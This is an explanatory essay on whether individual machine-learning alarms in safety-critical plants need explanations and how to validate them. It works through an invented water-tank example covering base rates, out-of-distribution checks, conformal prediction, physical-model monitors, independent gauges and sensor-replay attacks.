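# Explaining and validating individual AI decisions in safety-critical systems

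## One automated decision and the question of its explanation

Hospitals, power grids, aircraft and water plants increasingly use machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Much of this software reads a stream of measurements and flags events that look wrong, and a person then decides what to do about each flag. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to explain to such people how a model arrived at its output. The related task of validating a single decision means gathering enough evidence that the output is right about the world to justify acting on it. A single decision here means one output about one event, such as one alarm, rather than the system's average performance.

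Explaining a decision and validating it are different tasks, and either can be done without the other. A program may accurately explain why it flagged a tank even though the tank is fine. A technician who looks inside the tank can confirm that the flag was correct while knowing nothing about the program. It is still unclear how much the explanation helps the operator at the console, who must accept, reject or act on the output.

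### From measurements to an alarm

Ordinary plant alarms do not use machine learning. The chemical-process benchmark in *OperAItor* (2026) has 22 of them, and each sounds when one measured variable crosses a limit set by engineers. Anyone who knows the limit knows why the alarm sounded. This explanation is of limited use, because a single equipment fault can set off several alarms at once, and the operator cannot tell from any one alarm what to do.

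A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "normal" and "abnormal", and it can use many measurements together. This matters because a wrong reading may not be extreme. For example, a tank level of two metres is ordinary on its own, but very odd if the pump has been emptying the tank for hours with the inlet valve shut.

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, describes how many such detectors work. The detector learns from past records how the plant normally behaves. At each new moment, it compares the values it expects with the sensor readings and combines the differences, called residuals, into a single anomaly score. Other classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and express their score as a probability. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of a 90%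 probability that an image contains a tumour.

Someone must choose a threshold, t, to turn the score into a decision. If x stands for the measurements and s(x) for the score, the alarm sounds when s(x) ≥ t. With a threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.79 produces no alarm, while scores of 0.81 and 0.99 produce the same alarm, so an operator who sees only the alarm cannot tell them apart. A score of 0.9 also does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such alarms are right. In the case study in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, a better ranking of attacks above normal operation did not guarantee well-calibrated alarms.

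For a given threshold, engineers describe the classifier's performance with a pair of rates. The detection rate is the share of abnormal cases that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Engineers estimate both by running the classifier on cases whose true state they know. Suppose they try it on 200 abnormal cases and 50,000 normal ones, and it flags 190 of the abnormal cases and 50 of the normal ones. Then:

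- detection rate = 190 / 200 = 95%
- false-alarm rate = 50 / 50,000 = 0.1%

The denominator of each rate is its own group, so neither rate depends on how common abnormal cases are in the plant. An operator has the reverse question, because they already know that the alarm has sounded and want to know whether anything is wrong.

Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal cases but also flags more normal ones. McDermid and colleagues treat this balance as a choice that the developer makes for each system. For a self-driving car, a developer may accept many false detections of pedestrians in order to miss fewer real ones. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists unnecessary downtime, distracted operators and further human error among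 the possible results of alarm errors in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. An industrial-control specialist quoted in Communications of the ACM expects "a lot of false positives" from detectors that apply the wrong context to a situation.

### An alarm at a water-treatment plant

The following example and all its figures are invented. A water-treatment plant stores water in a tank. One sensor reports the water level, and other instruments report the flow in, the flow out, whether the inlet valve is open and whether the outlet pump is running. Once a minute, a classifier labels the past minute of readings, called a window, as normal or abnormal. Abnormal means that the level reading is false because the sensor has failed or someone has tampered with it.

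One window in 10,000 contains a false reading. A day has 1,440 one-minute windows, so about one such window should occur each week. (Real faults tend to last longer than a minute, but this example treats each window separately.) As worked out above, the classifier catches 95% of the windows with a false reading and wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal windows.

An alarm has just sounded, but the level on the screen looks ordinary. If the reading is false, the tank may be about to overflow or the pump may be about to run dry. If the reading is true, a shutdown would interrupt the water supply for no reason. The probability that the alarm is right depends on all three figures together and is far below 95%.

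Tampering is a plausible cause. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in industrial control, cites Stuxnet, malware that altered a physical process and hid the effects from plant operators. A normal-looking display is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What an explanation could be

A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular output. For the alarm at the plant, it might be that the reported level rose during this minute although the valve was shut and the pump was running. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance that over all windows it relies mainly on the mismatch between level and flow and hardly at all on the time of day. Engineers choosing a classifier can use a global explanation to check whether the model uses sensible information. It is less useful at the console, because it does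 not explain the particular window that set off the alarm.

CISA uses "explainability" for the reasoning behind individual decisions and "transparency" for how the system as a whole works. McDermid and colleagues instead use "local" and "global", and they also sort explanations by whether they come before, with or after the prediction. Timing matters a good deal in a control room, because an operator with a possibly overflowing tank can't wait a week for a local explanation the way an accident investigator can.

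Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2024) names linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees as examples. A small decision tree for the tank might check whether the valve is shut and then whether the level has risen before raising the alarm, and the path through those checks is the explanation. Wiggerthale and Reich add that simpler models usually predict less accurately, which is the common reason for accepting a model that nobody can follow.

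To explain an opaque model like this, people have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, the detector makes its decision, and a language model then writes an interpretation that has no effect on that decision. This separation protects the detector from the language model's mistakes, but it also means that the explanation could be wrong about the detector without changing any alarms. Communications of the ACM describes researchers who took a similar approach on an industrial-control testbed, running post-hoc methods each time a detector flagged an anomaly.

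*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) shows the kind of explanation an operator might read. A digital twin is a software counterpart of a physical plant, and this one used data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. During a stretch of data labelled "attack", the system flagged the first stage of the process. Its explanation described the tank level as abnormal, rising and unstable, and named a valve and a pump as the most plausible contributors. An operator could act on that, for example by sending someone to check the valve. But the researchers chose an alarm they already knew was correct. An operator has no such label, and a fluent explanation of a false alarm might read much the same.

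### Verification, validation and the single output

Engineers were deciding whether to trust machines long before machine learning, and they divide the work into verification and validation. NASA's *Product Validation* describes verification as proving whether "the product was done right" and validation as proving whether "the right product was done". NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* gives fuller definitions. Verification proves that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

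A product can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the water plant's contract might require the classifier to process each window within two seconds and to flag 95% of the false readings in the supplier's test records. The classifier may meet both requirements and still be wrong for this plant if the supplier recorded the tests on a tank with a different pump.

Not everyone uses the words this way. According to *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a 2017 book chapter, many people use "validation" for checking the written requirements against the real need. IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines it more narrowly as demonstrating that the safety-related system meets its safety requirements specification. The chapter also finds that there is no word for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately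 in circumstances the specification did not cover. A classifier could easily do this when it encounters a kind of sensor fault nobody thought of.

All these definitions apply to a whole system or product, mostly for practical reasons. Engineers have to decide whether to install a machine before it has produced any of the outputs that matter, and once it runs, it produces far more of them than anyone could check. The classifier at the water plant, for example, classifies 525,600 windows a year. So engineers approve a system based on evidence of how it behaves across the conditions they expect, which they collect by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration.

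Approval of the system does not guarantee that a particular alarm is correct. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on certification by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, states that the usual performance measures for machine learning are averages over a dataset, which are not enough to decide whether a system that relies on the model is safe. McDermid and colleagues thought the standards of the time gave no basis for assurance of systems built on machine learning. The operator also cannot tell from a detection rate of 95%, which is measured over many windows, whether the alarm that has just sounded for one window is right.

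Writers on critical infrastructure nevertheless use the word "validate" for the smaller task. In the procedure that Wiggerthale and Reich propose, the user first checks that the situation falls within the range for which the developers approved the model. The user then has "to validate the prediction based on the XAI output", and after that compares the prediction with experience.

### Must the alarm come with reasons?

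That procedure makes the explanation central to the operator's work. Wiggerthale and Reich present it as a concept that they have not yet tried in real use, and a water plant operator who follows it would be relying largely on experience from medicine. Of the 84 papers they reviewed, 38 concern health and only one concerns drinking water.

McDermid and colleagues reach a similar position by asking what different people want explanations for. They hold that an expert who uses a model's prediction to inform a decision will need a local explanation, delivered with the prediction, to decide in real time whether to act on it. They base their list of purposes on first-hand experience with developers, industry and regulators, and say that it would benefit from empirical study. Their claim is therefore a considered professional judgement rather than a finding that operators decide better with explanations.

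Delseny and colleagues argue that the need for an explanation depends on the person's job. They call explanations "definitively required" for a doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis before making a decision, because the doctor must understand why the model chose that diagnosis over the other possible ones. A driver who must take over from an automated system very quickly needs to know what the system does, what its limits are and what actions are available. Studying the model's internal logic could even do harm by taking up time. The water plant operator's needs fall somewhere between the doctor's and the driver's. Delseny and colleagues still regard how far certification needs explainability as an open challenge.

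Public bodies have not settled the question either. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists explainability among the "stringent requirements" of critical infrastructure, alongside deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation. CISA advises operators to ask for documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions, so that people can better understand and validate the outputs. It also recommends a quite different method, training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including their own senses. CISA calls it "an open question" whether current explanation tools would be adequate for operational technology.

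The advice about sensors makes the question a real one. A local explanation of the tank alarm shows the operator how the classifier got from the readings to the flag, but the operator can learn the actual water level from a second, independent gauge. If the plant has such a gauge, and the operator has the few minutes it takes to read it, must this alarm still be explained before anyone can rely on it?

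## What it takes to validate one decision

Whether a gauge reading is enough depends on what the operator wants to establish. Someone who calls the tank alarm "valid" could be making any of four claims:

- The software ran as specified. The classifier received the readings that the instruments sent, computed the score correctly and compared it with the right threshold.
- The input lay in the operating range, the set of conditions for which engineers have tested and approved the system.
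- The output is true of the world. The level reading really is false.
- The action is right given the costs. Shutting down is better than carrying on, considering how bad each mistake would be.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The software may run correctly on readings from a new type of pump that the tests didn't include. Readings well inside the tested range can still set off a false alarm, since every classifier produces some. An alarm can be right about the sensor when a shutdown is the wrong response, for instance because a hospital needs the water and the tank is hours from overflowing. An operator may also be right to shut down over an alarm that turns out to be false, just as people are right to leave a building when they hear a fire alarm.

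The same distinctions arise in research on certification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and observed that an algorithm can do what its developers trained it to do without doing what they intended. They describe a proposal by the US Federal Aviation Administration to judge systems by their intent (the specified behaviour is the desired behaviour), correctness (the system follows its specification under foreseeable operating conditions) and acceptability (anything extra in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety). The tank classifier could have all three properties and still give a false alarm, because its specification allows it to flag one normal window in 1,000.

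The easiest claim to check is usually that the software ran as specified. An engineer can store the readings, run the classifier on them again and compare the scores. This takes seconds, but the scores are as likely to match for a false alarm as for a correct one.

### How much the alarm alone is worth

The plant's figures are one false reading in 10,000 windows, a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million windows, which is about 23 months of operation:

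- 100 windows contain a false reading, and the classifier flags 95 of them
- 999,900 windows are normal, and the classifier flags about 1,000 of them

So 95 of 1,095 alarms are right, or 8.7%. The operator hears about eleven alarms a week, and ten of them are false. If b is the share of windows with a false reading (the base rate), d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

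P(false reading, given an alarm) = d·b / (d·b + a·(1 − b)) = 0.000095 / 0.001095 = 8.7%

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate of false readings. If one window in 1,000 contained a false reading, the same classifier's alarms would be right 49% of the time. CISA advises operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. But the base rate is the figure operators know least well. Maintenance records show how often sensors fail but are a poor guide to when someone will attack. In a week when other water plants report intrusions, the operator should assume a higher rate than usual.

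### Is the input within the operating range?

The detection and false-alarm rates come from tests, so they apply to this alarm only if this window resembles the windows in those tests. The simplest range check stores the lowest and highest value of each measurement in the test data and warns when a new reading falls outside that range. It can't detect an odd combination of ordinary values, such as a rising level with the valve shut.

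Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch these cases by comparing the whole input with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the rationale that neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data. The literature separates two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a replacement level sensor is noisier than the old one. In a semantic shift, something occurs that fits none of the classifier's classes, such as a leak in the tank wall, where the level reading is correct but the plant is not normal.

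Many OOD methods reuse the classifier itself. Some look at its features, the list of numbers e(x) that a neural network computes just before it chooses a class. They record the average features μ of each class in the training data, and measure how far the new input is from the nearest average:

distance(x) = smallest value, over the classes, of (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)

Here Σ describes how the features normally vary together, so a deviation in an unusual direction counts for more. Other methods use only the classifier's confidence and treat an input as unfamiliar if no class gets a high probability.

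Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both approaches measure the wrong thing, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the distance score separated them from the familiar images barely better than chance, at 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

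Confidence is also an unreliable check, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous image and very sure about an image of something it has never seen. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, setting each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The confidence-based methods also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

One obvious fix is to train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of strange images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects that merely looked different. Another is to model how common each input is and flag the rare ones, but a rare input does not necessarily come from a different source. Suppose that normal values cluster around 0 and foreign values around 2, both with a spread of 1. A value of −2 is rarer among normal values than 1.5 is, yet 1.5 is more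 likely than −2 to have come from the foreign source.

Li and colleagues worked with images and text, and a small number of plant signals may be easier to handle. Their main argument still applies to a tank classifier trained only to separate true level readings from false ones. That training didn't require it to learn the features of a leak, so it may assign a leak to either class with high confidence.

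Some changes are also too slow to show up in one time window. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time spans, because the lighting around a warehouse robot may fail instantly, while the plants around an agricultural robot grow over weeks. Dirt gradually building up on a level sensor is another slow change.

If the window fails the range check, the operator can no longer rely on the 8.7%, because nobody has measured the classifier's error rates in such conditions. The alarm could still be correct, since serious faults are often unlike anything in the training data. If the window passes, the tested error rates apply and so does the 8.7%.

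### How certain is the model about this window?

The 8.7% is for all alarms together, but some alarms are stronger than others. A classifier's score can show how strong an alarm is if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that nine in ten windows with a score of 0.9 are abnormal. Engineers check calibration by grouping past windows by score and finding the fraction of each group that was abnormal. If the fractions don't match the scores, they can rescale the scores without retraining the model.

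A calibrated classifier may not stay calibrated when it moves to a new plant. Suppose the supplier calibrated it on equal numbers of normal and abnormal windows. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the window is abnormal. At the plant, normal windows outnumber abnormal ones by 9,999 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 9,999, a chance of about 0.09%. An alarm with this score would be far weaker evidence than the average alarm. Even a score calibrated at the plant describes a group of windows, which may include both easy and hard cases.

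Pointwise reliability methods try to assess individual predictions. Schulam and Saria's *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) estimates how much a prediction would change if the developers had trained the model on a different sample from the same source. Retraining the model hundreds of times would measure this directly, but slowly. Schulam and Saria instead approximate it from the slope and curvature of the training error at the trained model's parameters, so their method also works on a model that someone else has already trained.

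Suppose the tank alarm has a score of 0.93. If the alternative versions of the model would give scores between 0.90 and 0.96, the alarm doesn't depend on which windows happened to be in the training data. If they would give anything from 0.30 to 0.99, the training data provided very little information about windows like this one, and the operator should discount the score. A stable score may still be wrong. All the alternative samples come from the same source, so a kind of fault missing from the source is missing from every sample. Li and colleagues make a similar point about methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks towards zero as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still turn up.

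Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, calls increasingly attractive for regulatory submissions. Instead of one label it gives a set of labels, and it promises that the set will contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The usual procedure is short:

1. Collect 199 windows whose true state is known and that played no part in training.
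2. For each one, compute an error score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort the 199 scores and take the 190th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new window, compute the error score that each label would have if it were the true one, and keep every label whose score is within the limit.

An alarm with a probability of 0.81 for "abnormal" has error scores of 0.19 for "abnormal" and 0.81 for "normal". If the limit were 0.30, the procedure would keep only "abnormal". With a limit of 0.85 it would keep both, so the classifier couldn't rule out either label at the 95% level.

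The number 190 comes from (199 + 1) × 0.95. If the new window comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 places when all the windows are ranked by error score. Ignoring ties, the true label stays in the set exactly when the new window lands in one of the lowest 190 places, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%. This holds however good or bad the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

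However, the 95% is an average over all the windows the plant might produce and all the sets of 199 the engineers might have collected. For one particular set of 199, the true coverage is usually between 92% and 98%. The averaging over windows matters more, because only 100 windows in a million contain a false reading. A procedure that always answered "normal" would be right 99.99% of the time and would easily meet the guarantee. The guarantee also permits 50,000 errors in a million windows, and all 1,095 alarms could be among them.

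Engineers can get a more useful guarantee by calibrating each class separately, using 199 windows that contain false readings. The 95% guarantee then applies to false readings in particular. At one such window a week, the plant would need almost four years to collect them. The guarantee would still be an average over kinds of fault. If slow drift caused 4% of false readings, the procedure could miss all of those and still meet the 95% guarantee.

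The guarantee fails under attack because the proof requires the new window to come from the same source as the old ones. An attacker who records a quiet hour and replays it later is choosing the input, which violates that requirement. The replayed window gets a low error score, so the procedure classifies it as normal while the tank empties. Installing a new pump could also violate the requirement accidentally.

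### Runtime monitors, physical models and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system while it operates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* treats the range check as only one part of this job and recommends that monitors also cover the sensor data, the context, the data flow, the model and its outputs. At the water plant, a monitor could detect late readings. It could also detect that a noisy sensor has repeated yesterday's readings exactly, although an attacker can avoid detection by adding fresh noise.

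A monitor can also use physics. The water level in a tank can change only as fast as water flows in or out:

expected change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / tank area

Suppose the tank has an area of 50 square metres, the valve is shut and the pump removes 1.5 cubic metres a minute. The level should fall by 3 centimetres in a minute. If the sensor shows a rise of 1 centimetre instead, the measured change differs from the expected change by 4 centimetres. If that difference is normally under 1 centimetre, at least one instrument is wrong or water is moving in a way that no instrument measures. We can't determine which of these has happened from the equation alone.

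Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, had a language model write checks of this kind for BATADAL, a benchmark of attacks on a water distribution network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. The model tested each proposed relation on a year of normal data before submitting its final set. The resulting detector is a fixed list of about twenty formulas and runs without the model. On seven test attacks, the best version flagged 87% of the attack hours, compared with 35% for the most accurate of six ordinary detectors. About 88% of the hours it flagged were attack hours. That share would be lower at most plants, because attacks there are rarer than in the benchmark, which has seven in three months, each lasting at least 24 hours.

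The physical checks had their largest advantage on four attacks whose effects the attackers had concealed, flagging between 82% and 99% of each, while no ordinary detector flagged more than 36% of any. In one of these attacks, the attackers replayed old readings from a pumping station, but the pressure readings at the neighbouring station were live, so the two no longer agreed. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues explain that a replayed reading looks harmless next to the large daily swings in water demand, but the relation between two neighbouring pressures hardly varies, so a small forgery stands out. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to forge every reading in the relation. Every detector in the comparison missed at least three quarters of another attack, in which the attackers altered a tank level on its way to a controller while the reported level remained in its normal band.

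A test at Argonne National Laboratory gave a less encouraging result for replay. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Each detector could flag up to 0.1% of normal samples, or about three false alarms a day with a decision every 30 seconds. None of the four families of detector caught the replayed readings on either system. These included detectors that learn how measurements depend on one another and so might be expected to notice a mismatch.

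The two results probably differ because the BATADAL attackers changed the physical process and used the replay to hide it, so the false readings contradicted the true ones nearby. Blakely wrote the disturbances into records of normal operation, where there was no hidden change in the plant to produce a contradiction. Almost all of the real facility's record was steady, and an old window of steady operation looks much like the current one. A physical check can expose a replay once the attacker uses it to hide a change in the process, but may find nothing before then.

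Blakely's other results show why it is risky to rely on one monitor or on the supplier's tests. The best classical statistical detectors caught induced oscillations in flow every time on the simulator, but flagged only 6% of the affected samples at the real facility. Neural networks flagged at most 12% of the affected samples there for any of the nine disturbances. One detector that looks for sudden changes rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a frozen sensor's reading doesn't change. A detector that compares levels easily caught the same frozen sensor. Simple limit alarms produced no false alarms, but missed most disturbances even at the highest severity.

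A fallback controller is a simple, well-tested device that takes over when the plant approaches an unsafe state. It reduces the harm from a wrong decision but doesn't show whether the decision was wrong. In the tank, a float switch near the top could close the inlet valve and another near the bottom could stop the pump, whatever the classifier's output. CISA recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. A missed alarm does less harm with a fallback in place, which changes how the operator should respond to the next alarm.

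### An independent check

All the checks so far use the same readings as the classifier. An independent check uses evidence about the event that comes from neither the model nor its inputs. For the tank, this could be a sight glass, a transparent tube on the tank wall where a person can see the water level.

Suppose this hand-read gauge disagrees with the sensor in 98% of correct alarms and, perhaps because someone misreads it, in 1% of false alarms. In a million windows, the gauge would disagree in about 93 of the 95 correct alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones. A disagreement therefore raises the probability that the level reading is false to 93 / 103, or 90%. If the gauge agrees with the sensor, the probability drops to 0.2%.

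The same calculation works for explanations. Suppose the operator reads the classifier's reasons and finds them plausible for 90% of correct alarms and 80% of false ones. About 86 correct alarms and 800 false ones then have plausible explanations, so a plausible explanation raises the probability that an alarm is correct only from 8.7% to 9.7%. An implausible explanation lowers it to 4.5%.

| Evidence | Probability that the level reading is false |
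|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 8.7% |
| Alarm and a plausible explanation | 9.7% |
| Alarm and an implausible explanation | 4.5% |
| Alarm and a gauge that disagrees with the sensor | 90% |
| Alarm and a gauge that agrees with the sensor | 0.2% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often it appears with correct alarms than with false ones. The ratio is 98 to 1 for the gauge and 9 to 8 for the explanation. The 80% is invented, but there are reasons to expect a high figure. Something in the readings set off each false alarm, and an accurate explanation will point to it. If a burst of sensor noise looked like a rising level, the explanation will sound sensible even though the alarm was false. Kshirsagar also warns that an explanation can match an expert's intuition without matching the model's computation.

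An explanation would be more useful if it helped operators recognise false alarms. If they found the reasons plausible for 90% of correct alarms but only 10% of false ones, the probability that an alarm with plausible reasons was correct would rise to 46%. Researchers have studied in trials how well people make this distinction.

The gauge's 98% and 1% figures hold only if its errors have different causes from the sensor's. If both instruments connect to the tank through the same pipe, a blockage can make both show the same wrong level. A second electronic sensor that sends its readings through the same controller protects against a broken sensor but not against someone who has taken over the controller.

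### Readings that an attacker controls

An explanation method works from the model and the input. If an attacker replaces the readings, the classifier computes its score from the attacker's values, and the explanation method computes its reasons from the same values. Neither calculation uses the actual water level.

If an attacker replays all of yesterday's readings, the score and the explanation will be the same whether the tank is full, empty or at a normal level, so neither can change the probability that something is wrong. Even a perfect explanation method would have this problem, because it would accurately describe how the model responded to false data.

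Partial tampering can produce an explanation that is accurate but misleading. Suppose the attacker leaves the level sensor alone and changes the valve signal from "open" to "shut". Water is flowing in and the level is rising, so the classifier raises an alarm because the level should not rise with the valve shut. The explanation correctly gives this mismatch as the reason. An operator would naturally suspect the level sensor, which is reading correctly. The explanation is still somewhat useful because it shows which readings conflict, but someone has to inspect the valve to find out which reading is false.

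Attackers have recently falsified the data on operators' screens in American plants. The FBI and six other US agencies issued the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it in July. It describes these attacks, which have hit water systems, energy companies and government facilities since at least March. The attackers used the internet to reach programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run equipment such as valves and pumps, and changed their programs. According to the FBI, the changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without operators being alerted. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

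The advisory doesn't report that the victims used AI to detect anomalies. A classifier given the same falsified data would have had the same problem as the operators. The attacks also show that a fallback controller needs some independence. If the tank's emergency shutdown is code in the controller being reprogrammed, the attacker can erase it along with the alarm. A float switch wired directly to the pump would keep working.

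Attackers can also target software models of the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes fast16, a sabotage program with components from 2005 that quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations. Few attackers have had such skill. The same article describes malware aimed at Israeli water plants that deleted itself because of a programming error, and whose sabotage function was unfinished. Physical checks are useful partly because an attacker must understand the process to forge a set of readings that agree physically. The security company Kaspersky expects AI models to give attackers more of that knowledge.

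CISA and its partner agencies had already advised operators in December 2025 to check AI output against other sensors. Their examples include human senses, vibration and temperature sensors, and voltage readings. Staff should also know what to do if the AI output is invalid. Where an AI system changes control logic by itself, the agencies suggest using readings from alternative sensors as a point where a person can step in. At the water plant, an operator might listen for the pump or check how much current its motor draws. Neither check measures the water level, but either can show that the pump is running when the screen shows it as stopped.

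### Whether to act

An operator doesn't need to be sure that an alarm is right before acting on it. Suppose that a missed event, such as an overflow or a ruined pump, costs 20 times as much as a needless shutdown. Let p be the probability that the level reading is false. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 20 × p, and shutting down has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Shutting down is better when:

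20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or 4.8%

The alarm alone gives an 8.7% chance that a shutdown is needed, so an operator who has no other evidence and no time to get any is right to shut down, even though more than nine in ten such shutdowns will be needless. An operator who gets blamed for each needless shutdown may learn to ignore alarms, which would be a mistake at these costs.

If the fallback controller's float switches prevent the worst damage, so that a missed event is only 5 times as harmful as a needless shutdown, the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%. An alarm with an 8.7% probability of being correct then no longer justifies a shutdown by itself.

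The next table uses the same costs to show what each kind of evidence is worth across the 1,095 alarms in a million windows. It keeps the original ratio of 20 to 1, and its unit is the cost of one needless shutdown. It leaves out the cost of reading the gauge or the explanation.

| What the operator does | Needless shutdowns | Missed events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 95 | 1,900 |
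| Shuts down at every alarm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shuts down if the explanation looks plausible | 800 | 9.5 | 990 |
| Shuts down if the gauge disagrees with the sensor | 10 | 1.9 | 48 |

The explanation saves 1% of the cost of shutting down every time, while the gauge saves about 95%. An implausible explanation changes some decisions because it lowers the probability of an event to 4.5%, just under the limit of 4.8%. The operator then avoids 200 shutdowns, which saves 200 units, but misses 9.5 events, which cost 190.

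A real fault might do its damage before someone can walk to the tank and read the gauge. If this happened in 10% of correct alarms, the cost of waiting for the gauge would rise from 48 to about 234, still far below the 1,000 for shutting down at once. Waiting would stop being worthwhile only if this happened in about half of correct alarms.

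## Deciding whether a decision needs its own explanation

An operator who can check a tank's level on a sight glass gains almost nothing from an explanation of the tank alarm. But many decisions cannot be checked so directly, and people also want explanations for other reasons. Engineers use them as evidence that a system is safe to install, and a patient may want to know why a hospital refused a treatment. Most of the debate about whether each decision needs an explanation comes from medicine, and some of its arguments apply less well to a water plant.

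### Explanations as safety evidence

Developers of safety-critical systems often write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*). For ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from testing against a specification. Nobody can specify in advance how a machine-learning model should treat every patient, so Jia and colleagues propose using explanations as part of the evidence. Clinicians can examine them to see whether the model relies on medically sensible factors. After studying a model that helps decide when to take patients off a ventilator, Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves.

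The need to find faults in a model is mainly a reason to explain a sample of its outputs before approval. Engineers at a water plant, for example, might explain 200 test alarms, discover that the classifier reacts to the time of day, and retrain it. They could do this without explaining any live alarms to the operator.

McDermid and colleagues do want the operator to have an explanation, but they distinguish between describing a decision and justifying it. Explanation methods describe a decision, for example by showing which inputs had the most weight, but they don't provide good reasons to believe the output. McDermid and colleagues look to the people who chose the training data and designed the model for those reasons. If they are right, an operator who has read the explanation of the tank alarm still has to look elsewhere for a reason to believe it.

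### The Wiggerthale and Reich procedure

Wiggerthale and Reich give explanations a larger role. Their procedure, R4VR, is named after its six steps. The developer works through reliability, validation and verification, and then the user works through the same three in reverse order.

The developer first uses explanations to find bias and other weaknesses in the model. The model then runs in real conditions alongside a human expert, who sees its explanations and a warning whenever it is uncertain, and corrects its mistakes. The developer retrains the model on these corrections, examines how it behaves in situations where it had trouble, and sets a permissible range for its use.

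The user then checks the range, the explanation and past experience, in that order.

An operator can catch some errors by reading the explanation. If it shows that the classifier reacted to a glitch in the plant's clock, the operator has a good reason to doubt the alarm. But if the classifier reacted to relevant readings, the operator has learned much less, because those readings may be false. The operator can also compare the alarm with experience, but most of the plant's alarms are false, so experience will mostly teach the operator to dismiss them.

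Wiggerthale and Reich (2025) ran the first trial of the procedure a year after its publication, using photographs of steel surfaces. In *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework*, they trained two neural networks to label each image as showing sound steel or one of four defects. The system issued warnings for 1,665 images, on which the networks disagreed or at least one was too uncertain. For the remaining images, Wiggerthale and Reich examined heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the networks, and picked out 67 more images in which the heat maps missed the defect. The explanations added about 4% to the number of suspicious images, but the paper does not report how many of the 67 the networks had mislabelled.

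Many of the suspicious images were badly lit. After retraining, one network's accuracy rose from 85% to about 98%, and the other's from 88% to about 97%. In the final test, only six misclassified images triggered no warning, and only two of those showed defective steel. This is a good result, but nobody had to read an explanation to get it, because the warnings came from disagreement, uncertainty and limits on brightness. It may also overstate the system's performance, since Wiggerthale and Reich had used the same test images to find the networks' weaknesses.

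No operators took part, so the trial did not show whether a person can validate a prediction by reading its explanation. A peer reviewer of Wiggerthale and Reich's paper also objected that they had not tested the system in real production. They agreed and replied that they had no industrial partner.

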